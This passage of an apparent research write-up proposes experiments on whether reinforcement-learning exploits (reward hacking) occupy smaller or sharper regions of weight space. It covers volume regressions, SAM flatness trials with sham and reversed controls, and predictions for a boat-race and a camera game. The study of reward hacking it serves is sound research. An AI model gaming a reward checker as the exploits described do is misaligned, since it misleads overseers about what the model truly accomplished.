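None of these outcomes tests the third version of the claim, that training ends in exploits less often because their regions are smaller. To test that version, the experimenter has to measure the regions, write down a prediction, and then count how often new training runs reach each behavior.

Those counts estimate the size of a catchment, the set of starting points from which training leads to a behavior. Scherlis and Belrose note that the probability of drawing a starting point in this set is almost exactly the probability that training produces the behavior. They suggest estimating this probability to test whether volume drives learning. In a small game, counting the runs that produce the behavior is enough to estimate it.

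Let p_E and p_I be the shares of runs that end in the exploit and in the intended behavior, and V_E and V_I the volumes of typical regions. Across several games, the experimenter can fit

log₁₀(p_E/p_I) = a + s · log₁₀(V_E/V_I).

If training reached regions strictly in proportion to their volume, and both behaviors had equally many regions, a would be 0 and s would be 1. That version is easy to refute. If an exploit's region is 10³⁰ times smaller than the intended behavior's but 40 percent of runs end there, the left side is about −0.2, but strict proportionality predicts −30. The prediction would hold only if the exploit had about 10³⁰ times as many separate regions. Reordering a network's hidden units doesn't account for that difference, because it multiplies both behaviors' regions equally.

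A weaker version of the claim is only that s is positive. With 12 games, the correlation between the two logarithms has to exceed about 0.58 to be significant. The test should also compare volume with a rival predictor, how often an untrained policy produces each behavior by chance. If adding volume doesn't improve on that predictor, exploration is the better explanation.

The games that suit the size comparison are a poor sample for this test. The experimenter chose them because training often reaches both behaviors. As a result, p_E/p_I can't vary much among them, and s will be close to zero wherever volumes differ by many orders of magnitude. A fair test also needs games in which training almost never reaches one of the behaviors. The mirror-image rewards described earlier can produce policies with that behavior, so the experimenter can measure them.

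If the size of a region doesn't predict how often training reaches it, the third version of the claim is wrong, but exploits may still be sharper and have less volume. Sharpness and volume describe the surface around a policy and don't depend on how training reached it. A developer could no longer rely on the small size of exploit regions to keep training out of them, but might still treat a small region around a finished policy as a warning sign.

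Exploits that are rare for reasons other than the size of their regions would not support the third version of the claim. The hardening in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* made exploits rarer by blocking them, which is unrelated to region size. Published exploit rates also usually describe how often a finished model exploits a task, not how many training runs end in an exploit policy. For example, *EvalSafetyGap* cites rates for two individual models, 0.6 percent for the language model DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9 percent for R1-Zero, a variant with additional reinforcement learning.

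### Training for flatness as an experiment

Another way to test the third version is to change how strongly training favors flat regions and see whether exploits become rarer. SAM can do this by computing each update at a nearby setting of the weights where the loss is higher. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (2020) introduced it to improve performance on new data by reducing loss and sharpness together. An experimenter can randomly assign runs to SAM or ordinary training, but SAM changes more than flatness, so a difference in exploits might have another cause.

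The most detailed evidence on those side effects in language models comes from *Flat-RLVR*, in which Kim, Lee and Yoon trained small models on mathematics problems with automatically checked answers. Their method applies SAM at every tenth update, with several adjustments for stability. They measured flatness as the average rise in training loss when they added random noise to the weights, in proportion to the weights' size. The rise was 0.443 after ordinary training and 0.060 after training with their method. This suggests that the intervention can change flatness substantially, but they calculated the loss on a fixed batch of answers, so the result isn't the same as a change in proxy regret.

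Accuracy on a single attempt hardly changed, at 15.6 percent with ordinary training and 15.2 percent with the new method. The share of problems that the model solved at least once in 256 attempts rose from 64.8 to 67.3 percent, although with three seeds the confidence intervals overlap. Kim, Lee and Yoon didn't measure reward hacking, but their results show that an experimenter could compare exploit rates between methods with similar accuracy.

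They also show that a lower exploit rate could mislead if SAM slows learning or makes the reward collapse. Without the adjustments, SAM reduced single-attempt accuracy from 15.2 to 9.8 percent in a separate comparison. In another experiment, the training reward collapsed to zero unless the researchers gradually reduced the size of SAM's perturbation. A model that earns no reward also earns none through exploits, but that isn't evidence about the size of the exploits' regions. In Deng and colleagues' loophole experiment, SAM delayed the exploit without preventing it, as slower learning would.

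The other is greater variety in the model's answers. Kim, Lee and Yoon argue that ordinary training widens the gap

D = log(π(common answer) / π(rare answer))

between two correct answers to the same problem, and that seeking flatness slows this down, provided that the flatness term outweighs the approximation errors. In the derivation, however, "correct" means only that the checker awards full reward. An exploit that fools the checker counts as correct, so the same argument applies to it.

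Suppose a model starts with nine honest answers for every exploit, which makes D about 2.2. If ordinary training raises D to 6 and flatness-seeking training raises it only to 4, exploits make up 0.25 percent of rewarded answers after ordinary training and 1.8 percent, about seven times as many, after flatness-seeking training. If exploits were more common than honest answers at the start, flatness-seeking training would preserve more honest answers instead. Both effects can occur even if the two regions are the same size.

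Results from supervised learning are a further reason for caution, because sharpness-minimizing algorithms still generalize well in some of the cases where Wen and colleagues found that flatness doesn't guarantee generalization. Flatness alone therefore can't explain why these algorithms work.

To separate these explanations, the experiment needs more than two kinds of training:

- ordinary training with a lower learning rate, so that proxy return rises as slowly as it does with SAM;
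- ordinary training with an entropy bonus that keeps behavior as varied as SAM does, and that fades out before measurement;
- a sham version of SAM that moves the weights the same distance in a random direction before each update;
- a reversed version that computes each update at a nearby setting where the return is better, which should favor steep regions.

The experimenter should compare exploit rates at equal proxy return, and again after much longer training, to tell whether SAM prevents exploits or only delays them. If flatness is responsible, ordinary SAM should lower the exploit rate more than the slowed, varied and sham versions do, and the reversed version should raise it.

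That prediction assumes that exploits have the sharper regions. Where they have the flatter ones, SAM should make them more common. This allows a test across games. In the boat race, the exploit is simple and emerges first. In the camera game, the exploit is complex and probably emerges after the intended behavior. If simple behaviors have flatter regions, which pilot measurements should check, the two explanations make opposite predictions:

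| Game | If SAM works through flatness | If SAM works by preserving rarer behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Boat race | More exploits | Fewer exploits |
| Camera game | Fewer exploits | More exploits |

If SAM reduced exploits in both games, neither explanation would be enough.

A result that matched the flatness column would be good evidence that sharpness influences which behavior training reaches. It would be weaker evidence about λ or volume, because SAM reacts to the steepest nearby direction and measures distance in a way that depends on the scale of the weights. If exploit rates didn't change, the experimenter would first have to use an invariant measure to check that SAM had made the policies flatter. If it had, and the exploit rates were equivalent within a margin set in advance, that would be evidence against sharpness influencing which behavior training reaches, even if exploits were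 still the sharper policies.
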